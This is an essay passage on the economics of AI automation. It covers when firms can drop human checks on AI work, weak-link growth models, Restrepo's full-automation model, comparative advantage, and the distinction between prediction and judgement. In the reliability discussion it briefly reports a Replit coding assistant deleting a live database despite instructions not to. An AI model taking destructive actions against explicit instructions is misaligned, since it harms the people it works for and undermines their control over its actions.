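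In general, dropping the check pays when the error rate is below k/(L − r), where k is the cost of the check, L the cost of an undetected error and r the cost of redoing the task. With the other figures unchanged, the required accuracy rises with the cost of an error:

| Cost of an undetected error | Accuracy at which dropping the check pays |
|---|---|
| $200 | 70% |
| $1,000 | 96.7% |
| $5,000 | 99.4% |
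| $50,000 | 99.94% |
| $1 million | 99.997% |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a range of 99.9 to 99.999 percent, which fits errors that cost about $30,000 to $3 million. Many office mistakes cost less, so their standard is too strict for much ordinary work.

The 35 percent threshold depends heavily on the check being perfect. If the check catches only 90 percent of the errors, the AI has to be right 89 percent of the time to beat the person. If the check catches half, the figure is 97 percent. It is also easier to justify removing a careless reviewer, since the firm is paying $30 for less protection. But the example overstates the person's advantage, because the person would make some expensive mistakes too.

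A firm also has to find out how accurate its system is and what its errors cost. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.6 percent, it would need to check about 500 tasks and find no errors. Costs are harder to estimate because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out, most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. In one case that Rabanser and colleagues cite, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost $50 and the last costs about $495,000. The average is still $5,000, but a trial of 1,000 tasks at 99.4 percent accuracy would produce about six errors, most likely all $50 ones. The firm would then wrongly conclude that errors cost less than redoing the work, and drop the check.

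Having people check the AI's work does not preserve most of the jobs. At 99 percent accuracy, a task that used to take $100 worth of human work still takes $31 worth, so the firm needs less than a third of its former staff unless the number of tasks grows.

### Two models of the firm

The example treats accuracy as fixed, but a firm can often pay for more of it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, March 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate its AI should be. Accuracy improves with more data, more training and larger models, but each further improvement costs more than the last. The firm keeps paying until the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves. It may automate fully, automate partly or buy no AI at all.

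Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to work out how much labour a given accuracy saves. A worker choosing between eight equally likely labels for an image faces log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. If an AI system suggests the right label 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other seven, about 0.75 bits remain. If the time a decision takes is proportional to the uncertainty, the suggestion saves 75 percent of the worker's time, not 90 percent, because the worker still has to consider whether it is wrong.

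A firm might keep people on a task because a more accurate AI would cost more than it saves. In an invented example, a firm pays workers $1 million a year for a task, the human work that remains is proportional to the AI's error rate, and each tenfold cut in errors makes the AI cost a hundred times as much. A system that makes errors 10 percent of the time costs $10,000 a year and saves $900,000 in wages. One that makes errors 1 percent of the time costs $1 million a year and saves only another $90,000, so the firm stays with the cheaper one. A supplier serving 100 such firms would build the better system, because it could save them another $9 million in total. But even that supplier would not spend $100 million to reach 0.1 percent, which would save the firms only $900,000 more.

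Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, where many experiments have measured how accuracy grows with spending. They identified 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about the accuracy each task requires. A language model, GPT-4o, broke the tasks into smaller decisions, and people checked some of its work. If each firm develops its own system, Li and colleagues estimate that automation is worthwhile for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if suppliers spread the cost over the whole economy.

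They conclude that partial automation is often permanent rather than a stage on the way to full automation. The 11 percent is a poor guide to office work in late 2026, though, because it covers only vision, and firms now mostly rent general-purpose models whose development cost many customers share. Partial automation also may not be good for workers, since Li and colleagues find that a shared system worth adopting typically does the large majority of the task.

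In July 2026 Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, asked when it is cheapest to give a task to AI alone. Their answer, in simplified form, is when

T/n + M + R_AI < C + R_H.

A firm can save money by replacing a person with AI when the AI's total cost is lower than the person's. The AI's total includes its running cost and a share of its training cost, while the person's includes what the firm spends to employ them. Both totals also include the expected cost of failures, including legal trouble and damage to the firm's reputation. As more places use the AI, each one's share of the training cost shrinks towards zero, so a firm may replace people even though the AI has not improved. Whole groups of workers could lose their jobs abruptly when the AI's total falls below theirs. Firms may still keep people for tasks on which AI is riskier.

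The two models lead to different conclusions mainly because they assume different costs. Li and colleagues assume that the last few points of accuracy are extremely expensive. Banerjee and Singh assume that as skill increases, the cost of AI capability grows no faster than the cost of human skill. They call this a premise and offer no data for it. Their rule also compares AI alone with a person, and it leaves out AI checked by a person unless the check counts as a separate task. In the $5,000 example, AI alone becomes cheaper than the person at 98.1 percent accuracy, but AI with a human check is cheaper still until accuracy reaches 99.4 percent.

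### Can better checking remove the person?

Nathan Witkin's *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that AI's unreliability will hold it back well into the future. The obvious reply is that the reliability thresholds depend on prices and methods, which change. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on the GDPx test, 12 percent, at $51.41 a task, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9 percent at $16.29, about a third of the price.

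Cheaper AI does not by itself justify dropping the check, because the price of AI does not appear in k/(L − r). Cheaper human checking is a reason to keep the check. If better software cut the cost of a check from $30 to $10, the AI would have to be right 99.8 percent of the time before the firm dropped the check. Cheaper AI helps by letting a firm buy more attempts and more automated checks.

For instance, the firm could run the AI three times, for $15 instead of $5, and take the majority answer. If the attempts fail independently, that answer is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At 99 percent accuracy per attempt, this comes to 99.97 percent, and the firm could safely drop the human check. But a model that misreads an instruction will probably misread it three times. Voting helps with the inconsistent agent from earlier, which might succeed next time, but not with the one that always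 fails on the same 20 tasks. The attempts also have to happen before any irreversible action, such as a payment, because a later vote cannot undo it.

A second AI system could decide which results a person needs to see. Suppose the first is right 98 percent of the time, and the total cost is $37 a task when a person checks everything. An automated checker costs $2 a task, catches 90 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good work. If a person examines only what it flags, the total falls to about $21, and the person sees 7 percent of the tasks. If the checker catches only half the errors, the total rises to about $60. It has to catch roughly 73 percent of them to cost less than checking everything by hand. That is harder when the checker has the same weaknesses as the system it checks, as the Center for AI Safety's automated judge did.

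The reliability argument is therefore about a changing cost rather than a fixed limit. Driving is the clearest case of a company removing the human from the task itself. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. This was a demanding test, because an undetected driving error can kill someone. But Waymo needed over a decade to reach this record, and it began on new roads in good weather.

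An AI that could replace workers in general would need comparable reliability in nearly every kind of work. If each kind required its own decade of engineering, people would keep checking AI's work in most occupations for a long time. If better general-purpose models improved reliability in every kind of work at once, the checks could disappear much sooner. Rabanser and colleagues call this the "gazillion-dollar question" and do not claim to know the answer.

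## Do tasks that stay human keep human labour essential?

If AI becomes reliable at some kinds of work long before others, then for years machines will do those tasks almost for free while people do the rest. The people still working could become more valuable than ever if the economy can't do without their tasks. But the scarcity of their labour would also give companies a strong reason to automate those tasks.

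### Weak links

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) built the most detailed model of such an economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They assume that total output depends on many tasks, and that extra output of one task can only partly make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. For example, a restaurant with unlimited ingredients but one cook can serve only as many meals as the cook can prepare, which makes cooking a weak link.

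To find out how much unlimited free work would add, divide the tasks into a group X, which AI will do, and a group H, which stays as it is. Total output Y satisfies

Yᵐ = aXᵐ + bHᵐ, where m = (σ − 1)/σ

and a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive economy, group X earns a share s = aXᵐ/Yᵐ of all income. Because σ is below 1, m is negative, so Xᵐ shrinks to zero as X grows without limit. Only bHᵐ remains, and this equals (1 − s)Yᵐ. The new level of output, Y′, therefore satisfies Y′ᵐ = (1 − s)Yᵐ, which gives

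Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the economy works like a journey in stages. A courier who spends 30 percent of each trip waiting at traffic lights could make at most 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as many trips if the lights disappeared. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by only 1.02. An unlimited free supply of the tasks that earn 90 percent of income would multiply output by 10.

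These results depend heavily on σ. With free tasks that earn 30 percent of income, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the multiple from 1.43 to 4.2:

| Income share of the free tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.43 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 10,000 |

At σ = 1, making even one task free and unlimited would make output infinite.

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that found an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these figures, because firms facing higher wages can also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the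 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 to 3.0 percent since 2000. This is what we would expect if σ is below 1, because the price of a task that becomes abundant then falls faster than its quantity grows.

All of this evidence comes from machines that did a narrow range of tasks. It supports a σ below 1 for the economy of the past, but it doesn't rule out 0.5 or 0.6 for an economy full of AI. The table shows how much difference that would make.

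The formula also holds everything else fixed, so workers whose tasks AI takes over don't move to other tasks. Suppose people do 100 equally important tasks, and AI takes over 95 and can do them without limit. With σ at 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining five tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise 72-fold, and labour would earn nearly all of it because the machines' work would be almost free. Nobody could retrain a whole workforce as electricians and kindergarten teachers, but the formula's gains are small partly because it assumes that nobody retrains.

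### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to work out how much past growth came from automation. They needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how much of each one machines did in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over roughly 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

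On a given task, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Apart from the effects of better education, people hardly improved at the tasks they kept. For example, a graduate today probably writes essays no better without a computer than a graduate did in 1950.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. At least 87 percent of the later growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) would have been lost, because the tasks still done by people would have limited growth. If automation had stopped in 1987 instead, the car industry, retailing and software would each have lost at least half of their later productivity growth, and computer manufacturing would have lost a fifth.

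These figures are fragile. If the true automation rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The results have also changed between versions. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) put the gap at 5 points or more, while the March version puts it at 3 or more across all the industries. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the economists gave in February, Balsinde writes that automation explained around half of growth. The economists mark the March version as preliminary.

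### Growth after the last task

Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation speeds up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Each simulation has three possible outcomes: machines eventually do everything, people keep about 3 percent of the tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

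If the historical pattern continues, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13 percent above its previous trend. In the faster simulation, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some tasks must stay human, income becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model no longer describes a possible economy.

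In his May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) barely changes the first simulation, but growth reaches 13 percent in the second. Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, dates that figure to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2 in the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). In a working paper of the same title as the slides, Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits without delaying its dangers, since damage to a single link can do great harm.

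Workers' income depends more on whether machines eventually do every task than on how fast they take tasks over. If machines end up doing everything, owners of capital receive all the income. If people keep even 3 percent of the tasks forever, labour stays essential. Machine work becomes so abundant that it earns almost nothing, workers receive all the income, and growth falls back to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

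Yet nobody could use growth statistics to tell these endings apart for a long time. In the slower simulation, all three paths look the same for the next 75 years. Jones and Tonetti also chose the permanent 3 percent to illustrate a possibility, rather than estimating it. Their examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. These examples are plausible, but the model contains no reason why machines could never do them.

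### The tasks left inside a job

Jobs have weak links too. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by the economist Alex Imas, observes that nobody wants a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who keeps the beat most of the time. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

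The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this theory to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). Their model multiplies together the quality of each task in a job to get the job's output. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

In an invented example, a worker has 12 hours for four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the four qualities multiplied together. Three hours on each task gives an output of 3⁴ = 81. If a machine does one task at a quality of 3, the worker can spend four hours on each of the others, and output rises to 3 × 4³ = 192. Even a machine with a quality of 2, lower than the worker's original 3, would raise output to 2 × 4³ = 128.

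With machines doing three of the tasks, the worker spends all 12 hours on the fourth, and output is 3³ × 12 = 324. If a fourth machine with a quality of 3 then replaced the worker, output would fall back to 81. Leaving wages aside, the last machine has to be four times as good as the others before it is worth buying. Automation can therefore raise the value of the people who remain. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate job losses if they simply average the scores of separate tasks, as Schaal's does.

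The worker in the example benefits only if customers will pay for better work. A client who was satisfied with 81 might prefer to pay less, and the firm could share the worker among several clients and dismiss its other workers. The effect on wages also depends on which task is left. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson which found that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Many other people can then do the work that remains. Jones contrasts radiologists, who still have most of their tasks and earn more than before, with Uber drivers, whose wages he expects to fall because driverless cars do the whole job.

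People may also lose tasks that they do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several adjacent steps without a person in between. Suppose people are better at the third step of five, but AI does the other four. Handing the work to a person and back takes time, so a firm may automate the third step anyway.

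### How quickly will the last tasks fall?

Jones notes that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. This is good for the people who do these tasks, but it also means that whoever automates them will make the most money. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this incentive out. It assumes a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks together, whereas companies would direct their research at the tasks holding them back.

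Coey also thinks AI may change numbers the model treats as fixed. Jones and Tonetti take their figures for how research produces ideas from a period when people did almost all the research. AI may help scientists find earlier results, combine them and choose better experiments. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up its own development in particular.

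Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose number could grow as fast as firms invested in them. This would change the model less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task, and a digital worker would be one more kind of machine. The disagreement is about how soon such machines will be good enough at the last few tasks. Coey, who was criticising an earlier version of the model, offers no estimate and concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

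The blogger Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The forecast extends the trend in AI's office and programming skills to physical work. The robot arms at Apple improved very quickly, but they were slow and had only simple grippers, so around 2030 seems optimistic.

The blogger's other point is sounder and does not depend on the date. An economy can have weak links that are not human. If robots did all the work but power stations took years to build, the shortage of electricity would slow growth without creating jobs for people. Jones and Tonetti's argument that weak links slow growth could therefore be correct even if human labour were no longer a weak link.

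Scarcity can even speed up the automation of the last tasks. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, a paper by three MIT economists, assume that machines improve at a task when they have more data about it, and that doing the task produces the data. It doesn't matter whether a person or a machine does it, so workers train their own replacements. In the simplest version of the model, where data about one task is useless for others, the economy ends up fully automated if

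σ ≤ 1/η,

where η measures how strongly extra data raises a machine's productivity. Because returns to data diminish, the condition holds whenever tasks are complements, meaning that σ is below 1.

The reason is that an economy with strong weak links has to keep producing the scarce tasks, which generates data about them until machines can do them too. If tasks were easy to substitute, capital could concentrate in the tasks that machines already did well. Little data would accumulate about the others, people could keep doing them, and wages could rise without limit. A low σ therefore helps to bring about the replacement of the remaining workers, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model it slows growth and makes those workers valuable.

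Farboodi and colleagues also consider data that is useful for related tasks. If a chain of such relationships connects every task to every other, full automation follows whatever the values of σ and η, and wages rise at first and then stagnate. But with a fixed amount of capital, the human share of tasks falls slowly, as a power of time. If it fell in inverse proportion to time and stood at 10 percent after 10 years, it would reach 1 percent after 100 years and 0.1 percent after 1,000.

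The result depends on the assumption that every task leaves usable data and that more data always makes machines better. Skills that depend on feel leave few records, and a negotiation between two company heads may leave only a signed contract. Farboodi and colleagues point to growing efforts to collect workplace data, so firms may be able to make the assumption true where recording is cheap. The result would not apply to any tasks that never produced useful data and were unlike all others.

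### If AI could do everything

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, argues in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that some people would still have jobs even if machines could eventually do every task. He defines AGI broadly, as computers being able to do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power (compute), including physical work through machines they control. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

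Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food, scientific research and national defence. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, and without the price of that work rising excessively. He suggests that crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics are supplementary, although he says the boundary will depend on what people want in future.

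In his model, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. A fixed number of people could never keep pace with an economy that grows without limit, so machines have to do most of this work. Some supplementary work stays entirely human, even though AI could do it, because compute is scarce. A society might prefer to use its compute for fusion power or asteroid defence than for replacing hotel receptionists.

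A worker's pay then depends on how much compute the worker saves. Suppose a computer system needs 500 units of compute to do an accountant's work for a year, and each unit rents for $100. No firm would pay the accountant more than $50,000 for that year. In general, if a unit of compute adds A to output and a person's work takes α units to replicate, the wage is Aα. People earn the most by using whichever of their skills would take the most compute to replace. Supplementary work stays human only when people do it for less than Aα, since employers would otherwise automate it.

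If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + C),

where Q is the economy's compute and C is the compute needed to replace everybody who works. Labour's share of income is C/(Q + C). If C is 100 and Q is also 100, workers receive half of all income. When Q reaches 9,900, they receive 1 percent. Their wages have not fallen, but the economy has become 50 times as large and none of the increase has gone to them.

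Restrepo's figures suggest that this is a long way off. He puts the world's total computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on an estimate from 2023, and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. All the world's computers would therefore equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match 8 billion people. The comparison is crude, because capacity has grown since 2023 and a program may need far less compute than a brain to do the same job. But it suggests that labour's share could stay large for decades after AI becomes able to do everything.

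Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, who wrote a formal response to Restrepo, also question whether compute will keep growing. The price of a given level of microprocessor performance fell by 48 percent a year in the decade to 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. They expect chip makers to struggle as components approach the size of atoms. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Better algorithms reduce the compute each task needs, which makes replacing people cheaper even if chips stop improving.

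How workers' wages change on the way to full automation depends on what is holding automation back. If compute is scarce, wages adjust gradually as firms can afford to automate more. If firms are waiting for better software, people whose skills AI lacks may earn a large premium because they are the last weak link. Restrepo finds that this premium disappears suddenly when AI can do the last of their tasks, so high wages could come shortly before a sharp fall.

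### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often reassure workers with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo explained in 1817. Even if AI were better than people at everything, it couldn't do everything at once, so it would make sense for people to do the work where their disadvantage is smallest.

Suppose a machine can write 10 legal briefs or teach 5 lessons in a day, and a person can write 1 brief or teach 4 lessons. The machine is faster at both. But in the time it takes to teach a lesson, the machine could write 2 briefs, while the person could write only a quarter of one. If the person teaches 4 lessons, the machine saves four-fifths of a day and can write 8 more briefs. The person's teaching is therefore worth up to 8 briefs a day, compared with the 1 brief they could write themselves.

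The principle guarantees that the person has something useful to do, but it guarantees very little about their pay. If the number of machines rises a thousandfold, the person's day is still worth 8 briefs. But if better software lets a machine teach 50 lessons a day, the person's 4 lessons save it less than a tenth of a day, in which it could write 0.8 briefs. The person would then do better to write 1 brief a day, and their income would fall from 8 briefs to 1.

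Restrepo argues that complete specialisation, with people and machines each doing only the work that suits them best, would not last. The machines' output would keep growing while the supply of human work stayed fixed, so it would soon be profitable to use some machines for the human work too. When a very large country trades with a tiny one, the large country usually produces both goods and its costs set the prices. Restrepo argues that AI would be the large country in an AGI economy.

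Restrepo is more hopeful about average wages, and argues that in a competitive economy they cannot fall below their level before AI. If they did, any representative group of workers could in principle leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. Some workers could still lose while others gain. The argument also assumes that the zone could get everything else it needed. If data centres outbid it for land and energy, its workers could be poorer than workers were before AI, although Restrepo thinks AI would help to expand the supply of both.

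Thompson and colleagues are less confident that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with a world that has no AI at all, but the economy is already partly automated, and workers may do better now than they would under full automation. They also doubt that AI owners with overwhelming political power would keep paying workers what their work is worth. Restrepo also assumes that doubling labour and compute doubles output, which may not be true if rare minerals or other materials run short.

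### Paying for a person

For some work, customers want a person. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet fans still follow human tournaments. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggles and achievements spectators pay to see. Jones suggests that richer societies may choose to value experiences that involve people, such as art, music and sport.

Restrepo thinks enough compute could overcome most preferences of this kind. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist, or keep a sick child from the best available treatment because it lacked a human touch. Where people do value the human touch, he models it as extra compute that the AI needs to compensate.

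This works for therapy if patients mainly want to get better, but not for athletics, where a faster robot is no substitute for a sprinter at any price. If people always spent a fifth of their income on services they would accept only from another person, labour's share of income could never fall much below a fifth, no matter how much compute existed. Restrepo's result that the share tends to zero depends on his assumption that some finite amount of compute can replace any work.

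Thompson and colleagues do not think the exception would stop the economy from growing, because growth may only require AI to do enough tasks. They add that people spend more of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer, which Restrepo's assumptions exclude. This could help workers, but only where customers care who provides the service. Someone who pays for a film may not mind whether people made it. A good test would be to offer customers the same service from a person and from AI, with equal results, and see how much extra they would pay for the person. They would probably pay a lot more for nursery care and little more for tax returns.

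The number of jobs that a preference for human workers supports depends on how many people each worker can serve. Millions of people can watch the same tennis final, so even a strong preference for human players supports few players. Care work and teaching employ far more people because each worker can look after only a few others. If demand for human service is to keep most people in work, it will have to be mainly demand for work of this kind.

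### Employed but not needed

*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who keep their jobs but find less meaning in them once a machine could do the work. Employers have to pay them more to compensate if wages are free to adjust, but workers bear some of the loss if wages adjust only partly. A developer can profit by demonstrating a machine in public before selling it, because the demonstration makes human work less attractive and increases demand for the machine.

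Restrepo thinks work has given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. Today, he writes, the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working. The models give a rough estimate that halving the workforce would reduce output by about 41 percent in a weak-link economy where σ is 0.3, labour receives 60 percent of income and firms cannot automate any more tasks, but by half a percent in Restrepo's economy once labour's share had fallen to 1 percent. Everyone in Restrepo's economy could have a job, and many could earn more than they do now, but they would no longer be indispensable, and a general strike would have little effect on the owners of the machines.

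## Can AI take over judgement as well as prediction?

Restrepo thinks judges might keep their work because computing power will be scarce. Other economists expect people to keep making decisions because they think machines are good only at estimating what will happen, and a decision also requires knowing how much each outcome matters. Some critics doubt that machines can make even good estimates when the subject is people, markets or wars.

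### The same forecast, different choices

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb popularised the distinction between prediction and judgement in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information about the present or future, and "judgement" to mean deciding what matters and how much each outcome is worth. They see machine learning as lowering the cost of prediction.

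Imagine a card company whose software gives a $500 purchase a 5 percent chance of being fraudulent. If the company approves a fraud, it loses the $500. If it declines a genuine purchase, it offends a customer, and it has to decide how bad that is:

| Choice | Cost if fraudulent (5%) | Cost if genuine (95%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | $500 | $0 | $25 |
| Decline, if offending a customer costs $10 | $0 | $10 | $9.50 |
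| Decline, if offending a customer costs $60 | $0 | $60 | $57 |

The company should decline the purchase if an offended customer costs it $10 and approve it if the cost is $60, although the forecast is the same. In general, it should decline when

p > c/(L + c),

where p is the chance of fraud, L the loss from a fraud and c the cost of offending a customer. The threshold is about 2 percent when c is $10 and 11 percent when c is $60. Better forecasting software improves p but does not tell the company what c is.

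Cheaper prediction can therefore make judgement more valuable. Suppose the company has no software and knows only that one purchase in 200 is fraudulent. Approving everything costs an average of $2.50 a purchase, while declining everything costs $9.95 if c is $10 and $59.70 if c is $60. The company approves everything in either case, so it has no reason to find out c. Then it buys software that finds a 5 percent risk in one purchase in ten and none in the rest. On each risky purchase, the wrong choice costs an extra $15.50 if c is $10 and $32 if c is $60, so the company now has a reason to find out c.

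This doesn't always happen. Perfect software would catch every fraud and approve every genuine purchase, so c would stop mattering. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2018), a more technical paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, finds that in complicated settings the effect of better prediction depends heavily on whether it lets a firm automate the decision. Judgement can also be valuable without employing many people, since the card company can settle on a value for c once and apply it to millions of purchases.

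### Can a machine learn what people value?

A machine can learn about people's judgement from their past choices, without having to ask them. Suppose a manager approves $500 purchases at a 5 percent risk and declines them at 15 percent. Her threshold must lie between those two risks. Since c = pL/(1 − p) at the threshold, she is treating an offended customer as a loss of between $26 and $88. More choices would narrow the range.

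Chatbot developers already do something similar by treating people's judgement as something to predict. They pay people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the second model rates highly.

But the estimate of c assumes that the manager made no mistakes. If she misread the risks, the software will infer values she does not hold. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that we cannot separate a person's aims from her errors by her behaviour alone, even if we always prefer the simplest explanation. If a hospital has spent little on very old patients, for example, we cannot tell from its records whether it cares less about them or has underestimated how well they recover.

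People face the same problem when they try to understand each other, and they manage by assuming that others are roughly like themselves. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing has absorbed many of those assumptions, so the proof doesn't put machines at a special disadvantage. Machines have more difficulty when a situation is new and there are no past choices to learn from, or when people haven't yet agreed on what they want. A machine could still propose an answer, as an adviser would, though this leaves open who is responsible for the decision. The division between prediction and judgement describes how firms share out work now, but it isn't permanent.

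### Theories that contradict the data

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study strategy and management, argue for a different human advantage in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They say that AI learns and extends statistical patterns in past data, while people form causal theories about what would happen if someone acted differently. People can believe a theory that the existing data contradict and use it to choose which experiments to run, whereas a machine that matched its beliefs to the data would never start those experiments.

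Felin and Holweg's main example is flight. In October 1903, after Samuel Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac River, the New York Times suggested that a flying machine might take between one million and ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. They had divided the task into the problems of lift, propulsion and control, and solved each one. Felin and Holweg argue that an AI system trained on the writing of the time would have repeated the experts' pessimism.

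The history only partly supports this argument. The evidence in 1903 was less one-sided than the newspapers suggested, because birds fly and the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before his death in 1896. The Wrights started from Lilienthal's tables of lift. When their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 small wings. They found that a constant engineers had used since the eighteenth century was about 50 percent too high. So the brothers departed from the accepted data because they had collected better measurements. Langley also had a theory, as well as government money, but his aircraft crashed into the water. A belief that contradicts the evidence is useful only if the person who holds it tests it and gives it up when it fails.

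The important question is therefore whether a machine can propose ideas that are not in its training data and find out which of them work. Machines can already do this in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses a language model to suggest changes to a program. Another program scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Larger results have followed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville writes that he doubted language models could produce insights at the frontier of knowledge until they began solving important open problems in mathematics.

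Mathematics suits machines because answers are easy to check. Research into physical causes is closer to the example of flight, but the evidence that machines can do it is weaker. In 2025 researchers at Imperial College London asked Google's "AI co-scientist" how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its leading hypothesis, that the pieces of DNA take tails from different viruses, was a correct causal theory that the team had already confirmed in the laboratory but not yet published. However, the system had access to an earlier paper by the same team that contained part of the answer, and people had chosen the question and done the experiments.

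These results refute the claim that AI can only extend the past. Felin and Holweg have a stronger case on decisions that nobody can easily test, such as whether to found a company on an idea that most investors reject. But most founders who defy the evidence are wrong, and we remember the few who were right. Showing a human advantage here would require comparing all the theories people backed with all those a machine would have backed. A fairer version of the flight example would be to train a model only on text from before 1901, give it a wind tunnel, and see whether it corrected the tables.

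### Lives that are hard to predict

Machines may also fail at prediction itself. Matthew Salganik, a sociologist at Princeton, and his colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge to measure how well anyone could predict the course of a child's life. They described the results in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). The data came from a study of 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages one, three, five and nine, recording 12,942 variables about each family.

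The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted or suffered material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training. Teams could see these outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for others. In all, 160 teams submitted predictions, many of them using machine learning. Salganik and colleagues scored each team by

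R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average among the families whose outcomes the teams could see. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0.

The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 percent smaller than if the team had guessed the average for every family (√0.8 is about 0.89). A simple statistical model using four variables the organisers had chosen beforehand did nearly as well as the best entries.

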